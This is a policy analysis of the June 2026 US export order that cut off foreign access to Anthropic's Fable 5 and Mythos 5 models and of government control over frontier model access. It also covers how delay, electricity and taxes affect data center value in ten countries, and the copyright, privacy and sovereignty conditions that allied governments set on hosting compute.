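The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a license to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either of two Anthropic models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order also covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s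 newest AI models over security risks* that the order was the first export control on specific AI models.

Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. BIS uses it to tell one company, privately, that it now needs a license for something the published rules allow. BIS sent Nvidia such a letter about its best AI chips in August 2022, weeks before publishing its first rule on them. The letter takes effect at once, and other departments don't have to agree to it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order to Anthropic had not gone through the review that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy give license applications.

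Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first restricts exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Japanese, and the letter did not identify any military intelligence use. The second allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision fits better, but it applies only to exports, so the government would have to persuade a court that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Anthropic could also have argued that the public version fell under an exception for widely distributed software.

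Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing that access to a hosted model is not a release of technology. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have little reason to decide the question. A future administration could therefore send a similar letter without knowing whether the letter would hold up in court, and the company that received it would have to comply in the meantime.

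The government acted after learning of a reported way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and later blocked it. Other explanations soon circulated. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions a claim that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Others saw the order as part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Kessler said BIS acted on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Officials have not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

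### Why Americans lost access too

Americans could legally keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality and no time to build one. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. The order barred a French student in Boston from using Fable 5 but allowed an American tourist in Paris to use it. Some of the employees who built and maintained the models were also foreign nationals. Anthropic therefore disabled both models worldwide on the evening the letter arrived. Its older models stayed available.

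Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it publicly. The company said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a law with a clear and fair process, but did not think a private letter met that standard. It added that the same test, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases. The government's position has some merit, because a published rule can take months to write and a dangerous model can do harm in days. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the letter covered every foreign country, or why the government didn't give Anthropic a specific account of its concern.

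### The G7 and the return of access

The order came while allied governments were conducting their own negotiations. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, the following Monday. There, representatives of several countries asked Lutnick about wider access to the models for "trusted partners," which could be countries or companies, according to diplomats quoted in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The countries wanted the models partly to strengthen their defenses against Chinese hackers. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s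 AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France raised the idea with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI two days later.

The White House did not publicly accept or reject the idea. An official said the administration had "an open line of communication" with allies and would address the security concerns with Anthropic's model. The allies had to wait, and the first exception went to American organizations.

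That exception came in a second letter on June 26, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to organizations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). The exception also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained under the original restrictions for four more days.

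On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned for users around the world on July 1. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, share information about misuse quickly and supply computing power for government research. It also said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad, although it no longer needed a license to offer the model abroad.

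Before the order, the plan was to add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. On July 2, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the administration were continuing that effort, and described the administration as blocking allies from the world's most powerful models.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI went through something similar without receiving an export order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, though it had hoped to start with a broader group. In a memo quoted by The Decoder, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would at first approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI's public account was milder. It said that the government had asked for the limited release and that it had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI planned to release the model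 generally within weeks and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

The legal framework for these requests was supposed to be voluntary. An executive order of June 2 told agencies to design a process in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners got them, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

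In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House had begun dictating which organizations could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' AI releases. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), the White House also called participation voluntary.

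The report and the denial could both be true, since the White House may have no formal procedure for approving a release and still tell a company which customers it would prefer. Altman's memo supports CNBC's account, at least for GPT-5.6. Kessler also warned at the House hearing that BIS could restrict the models of developers who skip the voluntary process, according to S&P Global. A company that had seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight would hesitate to refuse a request.

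### The position in December 2026

The June license requirements no longer apply, and since November no category on the control list has covered model weights. Public releases of new models have continued. Anthropic had a successor to Fable 5 on the market by the start of September, judging by Raschka's comparison of open and closed models. A company can now do most ordinary things with a frontier model abroad without a license, as long as it avoids embargoed countries and forbidden uses. The table compares the current rules with those under the June 12 order.

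| Activity | Whether it is an export | License under the June order | License in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a closed model's weights to a data center in Japan | Almost certainly | Yes | Ordinarily no |
| Letting a foreign engineer in California work with the weights | Probably | Yes | Ordinarily no |
| Answering questions from a customer in Tokyo | Disputed | Yes | Ordinarily no |

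The limits of the voluntary process are less certain. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to show its testing framework only to participating companies. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had already attended a meeting in Washington to review a draft. Officials completed the framework that month but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A foreign government therefore can't look up which models the framework covers or how to become a trusted partner.

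Allied governments can buy the public models like anyone else. Their access to restricted models such as Mythos 5 depends on whether the developer and the U.S. government are willing to grant it, and neither has published a list of the allies that have it. Britain has had at least some early access, because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. But a government that tests a model for a few weeks can't necessarily use it afterward to protect its own networks.

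### Training and serving models abroad

The June order applied regardless of where Anthropic's servers were. A Japanese customer lost access to Fable 5 whether the model ran in Ohio or Osaka, so keeping servers at home would not have protected that business. A second order of this kind would still disrupt a foreign data center more than an American one. If the company had learned to verify nationality by then, it could quickly resume serving Americans from its American sites. A site in Osaka would have few Americans to serve and would have to run older models.

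Eighteen days is about 5 percent of a year, and a data center that can run older models loses only part of its income in that time. The order does more harm to long-term contracts. A hospital group that builds its record-keeping around one model wants to know that the model will be available next year, and an American supplier can't promise that if one official can withdraw it by letter. Kerry (2026), a fellow at Brookings, points out that the order undercut the administration's own efforts to export American AI. Those efforts include packages of chips and models, and an order like this could disable the model after the customer had paid for the data center.

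Training abroad carries a different risk. A site in Britain would normally employ British engineers, and a letter covering the unfinished model would immediately bar them from working with its weights. The company could continue only if it had enough Americans to run the site, perhaps remotely from California. It could bring a copy of the weights home without an export license, but would need a license to send an improved copy back. A company that did all its training abroad to avoid American control would still have to send its American code and methods there.

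Relying on foreign staff is also a risk within the United States, because frontier developers recruit worldwide. The June 12 order would have barred a Canadian researcher on a work visa from a model they had helped build in San Francisco. Moving a project from London to Texas therefore doesn't remove this risk, though it probably makes it easier to find Americans who can take over.

A company can prepare by training enough Americans and permanent residents to run each foreign site for a while, keeping older models ready there, and asking BIS for written permission before it spends billions of dollars. It could also verify customers' nationality in advance, but many people would dislike giving a chatbot their passport details. None of these measures would have preserved foreign customers' access to Fable 5 in June.

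### Whether allies share in the control

The Diffusion Rule's abandoned control on weights was less restrictive for allies than the methods that replaced it. It would have let a British or Japanese company hold a frontier model's weights in its own country if an American developer agreed to provide them. The June 12 order treated British and Chinese citizens alike. Allies could not train frontier models together on those terms, because their engineers have to work with the same weights. Plans such as Egan's, which would place frontier training in a few closely allied countries, need some lasting assurance that allied staff will keep their access.

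The June 26 letter's exemption for listed organizations and their foreign employees is a workable model for such an assurance. The Commerce Department could put allied ministries, companies and laboratories on a similar list and promise not to remove them without notice. Lutnick's first list favored American organizations, and he did not promise to keep any organization on it for a set time.

The order gave the United States no lasting monopoly on using frontier AI, since foreigners regained access to Fable 5 at the same time as the American public. Americans' advantage is early access to the restricted models, and its value depends on how long others have to wait. In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. If allies received each new restricted model a month after American companies did, they would lose perhaps a third of that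 lead. A month could matter a great deal in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders are searching for the same weaknesses.

Within the United States, a few officials hold most of this power. Lutnick restricted the models, chose who got Mythos 5 back and lifted the restrictions, all by letter and within three weeks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Allied governments are in an even weaker position than American companies, which at least attend the meetings where officials discuss the framework.

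## Electricity, speed and cost: where a data center pays

A company that may legally send its chips and models abroad must still decide whether a foreign site would make more money than one at home. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a financial model of data centers in ten countries and found that the date a site opens matters more than either cheap electricity or generous tax breaks, which people often cite to explain overseas projects. They measure speed by time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips.

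### A 100-megawatt site in ten countries

The ten countries are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, India, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. In the model, a hyperscaler in each country pays for a new 100-megawatt data center out of its own profits, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips and runs it for twelve years, replacing the chips every four. Construction, electricity, cooling and taxes vary by country, as does how long it takes to get power. The researchers averaged the results of two runs, one in which the company generates its own electricity from gas until the grid connection is ready and one in which it waits for the grid.

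They assume that a GB200 rents for $10 an hour at first and is busy 70 percent of the time. A month has about 730 hours, so each chip brings in:

730 × 0.7 × $10 ≈ $5,100 a month

The whole site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, which implies it has about 39,000 chips. Revenue then drops as better chips come onto the market, perhaps to tens of millions of dollars a month before the company replaces the old chips.

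The model turns these cash flows into a single value by subtracting costs and taxes and discounting future money by about 6 percent a year, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. It then adds the value of the business at the end of the twelve years, which it sets at eight times average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. The model values the American site at roughly $10 billion.

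### The price of a year's delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues then changed one assumption at a time to see how much value the American site would lose.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
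| 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan | $172 million |
| On-site gas turbines at twice the price | $168 million |
| No immediate tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |
| Hot climate | $60 million |

A company would therefore do better to pay double for electricity for the life of the site than to open a year late. Electricity is a small expense next to what the chips earn. At the model's price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site running at full power would pay:

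100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.075 ≈ $66 million a year

The same site could earn up to $2.4 billion a year while its chips are new. Land and builders' wages matter even less, because most of the capital cost is computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, and land is only about 1 percent. India's cheaper construction doesn't make up for its slower timelines.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give three reasons why delay is so expensive. Revenue arrives later, money already spent on the site earns nothing in the meantime, and a developer that gets its compute late falls behind in research. The first reason seems to account for almost all of their figure. Moving a $10 billion project back by a year at a 6 percent discount rate reduces its value by:

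$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $566 million

That is slightly more than the model's $543 million. The other two reasons could add a lot for a real company, so the model's figure is probably too low for a frontier developer. A builder with loans must keep paying interest during a delay, though the largest bill, for chips, usually comes near the end of construction. For OpenAI or Anthropic, a year without a planned cluster could also mean a weaker AI model and fewer customers.

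The comparison with electricity is less reliable because it uses low American prices, and British industry pays about three times as much. Losses in the model rise in proportion to the price, so a site paying triple would lose about $880 million, as much as from an 18-month delay. A company can mostly ignore differences in electricity prices between American states, but not between Texas and England.

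### Taxes and tariffs

A company that builds abroad gives up American state tax incentives but may get foreign ones. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators that serve customers worldwide. The holiday could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than $500 million and, in an optimistic case, would lift India above the United States in the model's ranking. India had not put the policy into effect by June 2026, and American companies would still owe some US tax on their global profits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think India would do better to approve projects faster, which could be worth about as much to a company and cost the public far less.

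An American tariff on servers pushes companies to build abroad, because it raises the cost of building only in the United States. The $172 million estimate assumes that buyers bear 60 percent of the tariff. That loss is hypothetical for now, because the chip tariffs the Trump administration imposed in January 2026 exempt chips for American data centers.

The tax on foreign data centers that Trump threatened in November would favor American sites, and it might not have to be very large to offset the UAE's advantage over the United States. In the model, that advantage is only 3.5 percent of the site's value, or about $350 million over the site's life.

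### Time to power by country

| Country | Months from approval to first running chips |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Most of the other countries fall between two and three years. The American figure is the average of 18 months for a site with its own power and 30 months for one that waits for the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues based these estimates on twenty American projects in Epoch AI's data, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They added five months to each average because queues are growing and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects.

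They are less confident about the other countries. The UAE estimate depends largely on one project, the Abu Dhabi campus, so its two-month lead over the United States doesn't mean much. The year-and-a-half gap between the United States and Germany is much more likely to be real.

The UAE is fast partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Germany has one of the most congested grids in Europe, and the many data centers around Frankfurt have used up capacity there. Some developers are reportedly turning to Belgium instead. In Britain, a grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. A 720-megawatt project in Northumberland is expected to open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036. South Korea has delayed more than half of its recent grid upgrades, including a major line to the Seoul region that is eight years late.

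### The wait for a grid connection

Before a large data center can connect, the grid operator has to check whether existing power plants and lines can handle the extra load when demand peaks. Often they can't, so new ones have to be built. In the United States, connecting a new power plant took five years on average in 2023, compared with less than two between 2000 and 2007. American companies built about 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year between 2012 and 2016.

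Equipment is also scarce. Power travels long distances at high voltage, and large transformers reduce the voltage for users. The average wait for a large transformer in North America is now more than two years, up from one year before the pandemic, and some buyers wait five.

Developers make the queues worse by filing requests for sites they may never build, or several requests for the same project. Grid operators then plan for demand that never appears. According to industry insiders cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, developers drop two-thirds of data center requests when they have to pay.

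A data center that can briefly use less power is easier to connect to the grid, which has spare capacity most of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those sites could cut their demand 1 percent of the time. Training should be better suited to these cuts than customer inference, since a company can pause a training run for an hour without leaving customers waiting, though it would still be paying for tens of thousands of idle chips.

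### Power from gas turbines on site

Many American developers avoid the queue by building a small power plant beside the data center, usually with gas turbines or engines, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, the operator applied on January 11, 2025, for permission to run ten gas turbines and received it eleven days later. The first phase opened within 13 or 16 months (the Carnegie paper gives both figures).

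On-site power can bring a data center's opening forward by a year or more. Brookings notes that American developers are installing it faster than their competitors in most other major economies, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's without it. The American lead in speed is somewhat fragile because it depends on turbines that are getting harder to buy. Large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Fuel cells arrive within three or four months but cost much more.

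Electricity from a private plant usually costs more than grid power, partly because the site needs spare turbines and often batteries in case something breaks. The price of gas hardly matters. Doubling it would cost the modeled site only $20 million, compared with $168 million for doubling the price of the turbines. Pollution is a bigger problem, since a gas plant for one Google data center in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco.

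On-site gas works well for data centers that need a few hundred megawatts, but contractors have little experience with private plants of several gigawatts, and such plants are difficult to keep reliable. A five-gigawatt campus would use more electricity than London does on average. Gas is therefore least able to supply the largest frontier facilities, which have the most to gain from opening early. Because of these limits, most operators treat on-site gas as a temporary source until the grid connection is ready.

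### The same facility in Texas and Germany

Suppose a hyperscaler gets approval in January 2027 to build the model's 100-megawatt site in either Texas or Germany. The American estimate is for a state that welcomes data centers, so it fits Texas reasonably well. In the model, the site takes another year to reach full capacity after its first chips start running.

| Stage | Texas | Germany |
|---|---|---|
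| Approval | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| First running chips | January 2029 | July 2030 |
| Full capacity | January 2030 | July 2031 |

Based on the model's figure for an American site, the 18-month difference costs the company $877 million, or nearly 9 percent of the project's value. If electricity cost twice as much in Germany as in Texas, the company would lose another $441 million, for a total of about $1.3 billion.

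Even if Germany gave the company free electricity, the German site would be worth about $436 million less than the Texas site, where power costs the company $441 million. Getting the German site running a year and a half sooner would raise its value more than free electricity would, and would cost German taxpayers less. The company might still choose Germany for customers whose data has to stay in the European Union, but it would have little reason to train models there.

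This comparison starts only when the project has approval. Since August 2026, getting that far has become much harder in Texas.

### Limits on building in the United States

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center project seeking a grid connection. No project could move forward until they finished the audit, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026).

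The Texas requests add up to more than a third of the generating capacity of the United States. Epoch AI expects the world's AI data centers to use somewhat more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, so most of the requests can't become working sites by then. An audit that removed the speculative ones could eventually speed up the rest.

Serious projects have had to wait too. The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT expected to finish by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*), but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned developers not to count on a predictable timeline. The firm also noted that the audit covers tax incentives and on-site generation, so a developer can't assume that buying its own turbines will keep it out of the dispute.

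The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion, as Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. Spread evenly, that is about $30 million per 100 megawatts, a sixth of the Carnegie model's figure for a three-month delay. The two estimates probably count different losses, but the gap is a good reason to treat the model's dollar figures as approximate.

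Texas also made concessions in the connection rules its regulator adopted in September, which drop the nonrefundable fee proposed in March and give projects longer to start drawing power, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. Developers will welcome this, though a fee might have discouraged some speculative requests. A 2025 state law also requires sites of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information about their plans and accept cuts to their power supply, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

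New York went further on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, for up to a year, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). It applies to sites that draw 50 megawatts or more (Stanciuc, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*, 2026). By early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026).

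Other states have been slower to act. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict new data centers, and Maine's legislature passed a moratorium that the governor vetoed (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Most restrictions in force are local. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's best-known data center hub, voted to pause new applications (DCD).

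Developers have so far avoided much of this opposition by moving to friendlier states. The Texas pause is more serious than New York's moratorium because Texas is one of those states.

A company that builds abroad avoids American county boards but still faces the shortage of transformers and turbines, since foreign sites need the same equipment. Building abroad helps most where the grid has spare capacity. Finland has surplus wind power, and France has identified four sites, all near power stations, that could connect almost immediately.

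### If American projects slip by a year

The UAE ranks first in the model, the United States second, India fifth and Germany last. If the typical American project took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If it took nine months less, the United States would rank first. India would rise to second if its projects took a year less.

A loss of only about 5.5 percent of the site's value moves the United States from second to fifth, so Finland, Canada and India must be close behind. The ranking also leaves out the war with Iran, which could push the UAE from first place to below the United States.

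If data centers took longer to build in the United States, the case for building in allied countries would therefore strengthen at least as much as the case for building in the Gulf. American companies also need no license to send chips to Finland or Canada.

But the model estimates the value of one data center at a time, and a country that suits one may not have enough electricity for twenty. Finland uses about ten gigawatts on average, so a one-gigawatt campus would add about a tenth to national demand. The next campus would probably face a longer wait and higher prices. Finland could take some, but not most, of the projects that the United States delays.

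A one-year delay is possible but has not happened yet. The Texas audit was supposed to take about four months, and developers can still build in other states. The model's figures would also exclude much of the lost time, because they count from an approval that projects stuck in the audit haven't yet reached.

### Size, permits and revenue

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. They worked mostly from public data, and companies keep their costs and contracts private. A 100-megawatt site is also well below frontier scale. Epoch AI put the largest data center at about one gigawatt in March 2026, and sites of two or three gigawatts may follow within five years. The financial results should hold fairly well for larger sites because most costs grow in proportion to size. The timelines may not, because a gigawatt is much harder to get from a crowded grid or from turbines.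 The American timeline is the most likely to hold at that scale, since most of the projects behind it are far larger than 100 megawatts.

Early permitting could change the comparison between countries more. The model leaves out finding a site and getting the first permits, which companies rarely disclose. Colt's 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai opened six years after the company bought the land, but the researchers based India's grid timeline mainly on Colt projects that took about three and a half years. They also compare the six years in Mumbai directly with 13 months at Abilene, which is unfair to India because the Mumbai figure counts from the land purchase.

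The assumption that a site earns the same revenue in every country matters most. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the site's value, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. The researchers compared what Google and Amazon charge to rent an older generation of chips. Prices in most of the countries were within 10 percent of one another, but South Korea's were 23 percent higher. If a Korean site could keep charging that much more, and its value rose at the same rate, it would gain nearly 40 percent, enough to make up for a 40-month wait and probably to put South Korea first.

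These prices are for inference, and they would probably fall as more data centers opened there. A company training its own model gets the same use from a chip in Seoul as from one in Texas, so it is fair to assume equal revenue for training. For customer inference, a country where data centers take longer to build could still be the better location if customers there pay higher prices.

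## What allied governments want and the conditions they set

An American company will usually wait longer for a working data center in an allied country than in Texas. Allied governments still want the investment, because few are content to rely entirely on AI that runs on another continent. They also expect data centers to comply with local rules on copyright, privacy and ownership, some of which conflict with American law or with a developer's need to protect its models.

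### Why governments want compute at home

A government with AI data centers on its soil could train and run military models without sending its secrets abroad. It could also inspect the sites, press for safety tests and tax the operators. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the tax revenue could become essential if automation moves income from local workers to foreign companies. Jobs are a weaker reason to host data centers. A £10 billion campus planned at Blyth in northeast England should create 400 permanent on-site jobs, according to *Data centres*, a 2026 briefing for the British Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues. That is £25 million of investment per job.

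Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosting compute to exporting oil, arguing that a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by taking it offline. But the industry could replace that compute within weeks if it had powered buildings ready, so the threat would work better against a single company that had put much of its compute in the country.

American companies run many of the largest data centers abroad, and these sites give host governments only part of what they want.

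| Aim | What an American-run site provides | What the host still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Machines under local guard | Control of the model and its updates |
| Tax | Revenue from the site and its local business | Revenue from profits earned elsewhere |
| Regulation | Power to inspect the site and set conditions | A say in decisions at the American headquarters |
| Secure supply | Chips already in the country | Replacement chips, software and Washington's consent |

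A ministry would have more control if it ran an open-weight model on its own chips, but the model would be a few months behind the best. That is probably good enough for processing tax returns but may not be for defending a network against state hackers.

### Copyright and training

Developers copy huge amounts of text, pictures and music to train a model, and countries disagree about when this requires permission. British law has an exception for analyzing copyrighted works by computer, but only for noncommercial research. The government wanted a broad exception that would let copyright owners opt out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, and the government has delayed any change, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

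Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London over photographs used to train an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's further argument that the finished model was itself an illegal copy. Under that ruling, training a model in the United States and bringing the weights to Britain carries less legal risk than training it in Britain. Getty obtained permission to appeal.

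A Munich court took a different view of finished models a week later. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics. If higher courts agree, a company could infringe copyright in Germany just by keeping a model's weights on a server there.

EU law lets companies analyze works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. The EU's AI Act also requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs, wherever the model was trained, so a company can't avoid the requirement by training in Texas. Japan is much more permissive and generally allows even commercial developers to copy works for data analysis without permission. Copyright is therefore a good reason to avoid training in Britain, but not in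 allied countries generally.

### Privacy law and American disclosure orders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits transfers of personal data to other countries. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States without enough protection. The EU and the United States agreed on new transfer rules the same year, but the EU's highest court had already struck down two earlier arrangements. Many companies would rather keep European data in Europe than rely on rules that might also be struck down, so privacy law creates demand for local inference.

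The GDPR gives AI developers a reason to train models outside Europe. It covers data handled through a company's European establishment, even when the people concerned live elsewhere. If a developer's German subsidiary trained a model on web pages, the law could protect Americans named on those pages as well as Germans. The company would avoid that problem by training in Ohio.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. But under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company may therefore have to break one law to obey the other. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that the company would get French approval before giving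 French citizens' data to American authorities.

Britain and Australia have reduced the conflict by signing agreements with the United States that let each side's investigators send orders directly to the other's companies. The EU opened talks on a similar agreement in 2019, but the talks made slow progress. A European hospital can protect its stored records by keeping the encryption keys itself, but this helps less with AI, because the machine normally has to decrypt a record before the model can read it.

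### Investment review and demands for local control

Many allied governments review foreign purchases of sensitive companies. When the American investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund agreed to buy AirTrunk, an Australian data center company, for A$24 billion in 2024, they needed the Australian government's approval, and they completed the purchase within four months. Reviews like this probably discourage few American buyers, though officials can set conditions on security and access to data. A company that builds a new site may face less scrutiny than one that buys a local firm. Britain's main law on such reviews, for example, mostly covers acquisitions.

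France goes much further in protecting sensitive government data. Its SecNumCloud security label limits any single shareholder from outside the EU to 24 percent of a cloud company, and all such shareholders together to 39 percent. Google can't meet these limits, so it supplies its software to S3NS, a company controlled by the French defense group Thales. S3NS earned the label in December 2025. A frontier developer could copy this arrangement only by putting its model weights in a data center that a French company runs. It would then lose control over the staff and the keys, which is the main protection an American operator offers.

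Governments also ask for a share of the computing power or other local benefits. At the Stargate site in Norway, the owners were to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*. Britain published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant in October 2026 that asks developers to meet high environmental standards and invest in skills. In return, "strategic" projects get help with a faster grid connection, and "exceptionally strategic" ones may run gas turbines on site until they are connected. This help is valuable to developers because even a few months' delay would cost them as much as funding many apprenticeships.

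### The EU's sovereignty measures

European officials use the term "technological sovereignty" for their aim of depending less on foreign technology. The EU is pursuing it through regulation, government purchasing and public investment.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to guard nonpersonal data in the EU against unlawful access by foreign governments. It also bans most fees for switching to another provider from January 2027. Supporters of spreading American AI expect early customers to stay because leaving is expensive, and this law is meant to make leaving cheaper. A customer would still have to rewrite software built around its old provider's services, so the effect may be modest.

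In October 2025 the European Commission published a scoring system for its own cloud purchases that covers who owns a supplier, which foreign laws apply to it and where its technology comes from. The Commission has been working on a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. EU laws on this scale usually take well over a year to pass, and this one is not yet in force.

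American companies can still build in the EU, and some have adapted to the demand for local control. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud, based in Germany and run by EU residents. Its parent company is still in Seattle, so European customers have to decide whether local staff and a German subsidiary could resist an American order.

The EU has less than 5 percent of the world's compute. In November 2026 its special envoy for industrial AI proposed a target of 15 percent by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*. If the world's compute keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow about 40-fold in four years, and Europe's would have to grow at least 120-fold to reach the target. That is hard to imagine without American chips and probably American companies.

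### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. Its partners were Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centers and rents out the chips. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 eventually, at several sites including Cobalt Park near Newcastle. OpenAI wanted the chips to run its models for customers who care which country's law applies, such as banks, public services and national security agencies. Nvidia also expected OpenAI to use them to run its models.

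On April 9, 2026, OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data center project. The company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* names copyright as the main regulatory concern, but suggests that wider uncertainties may lie behind the decision.

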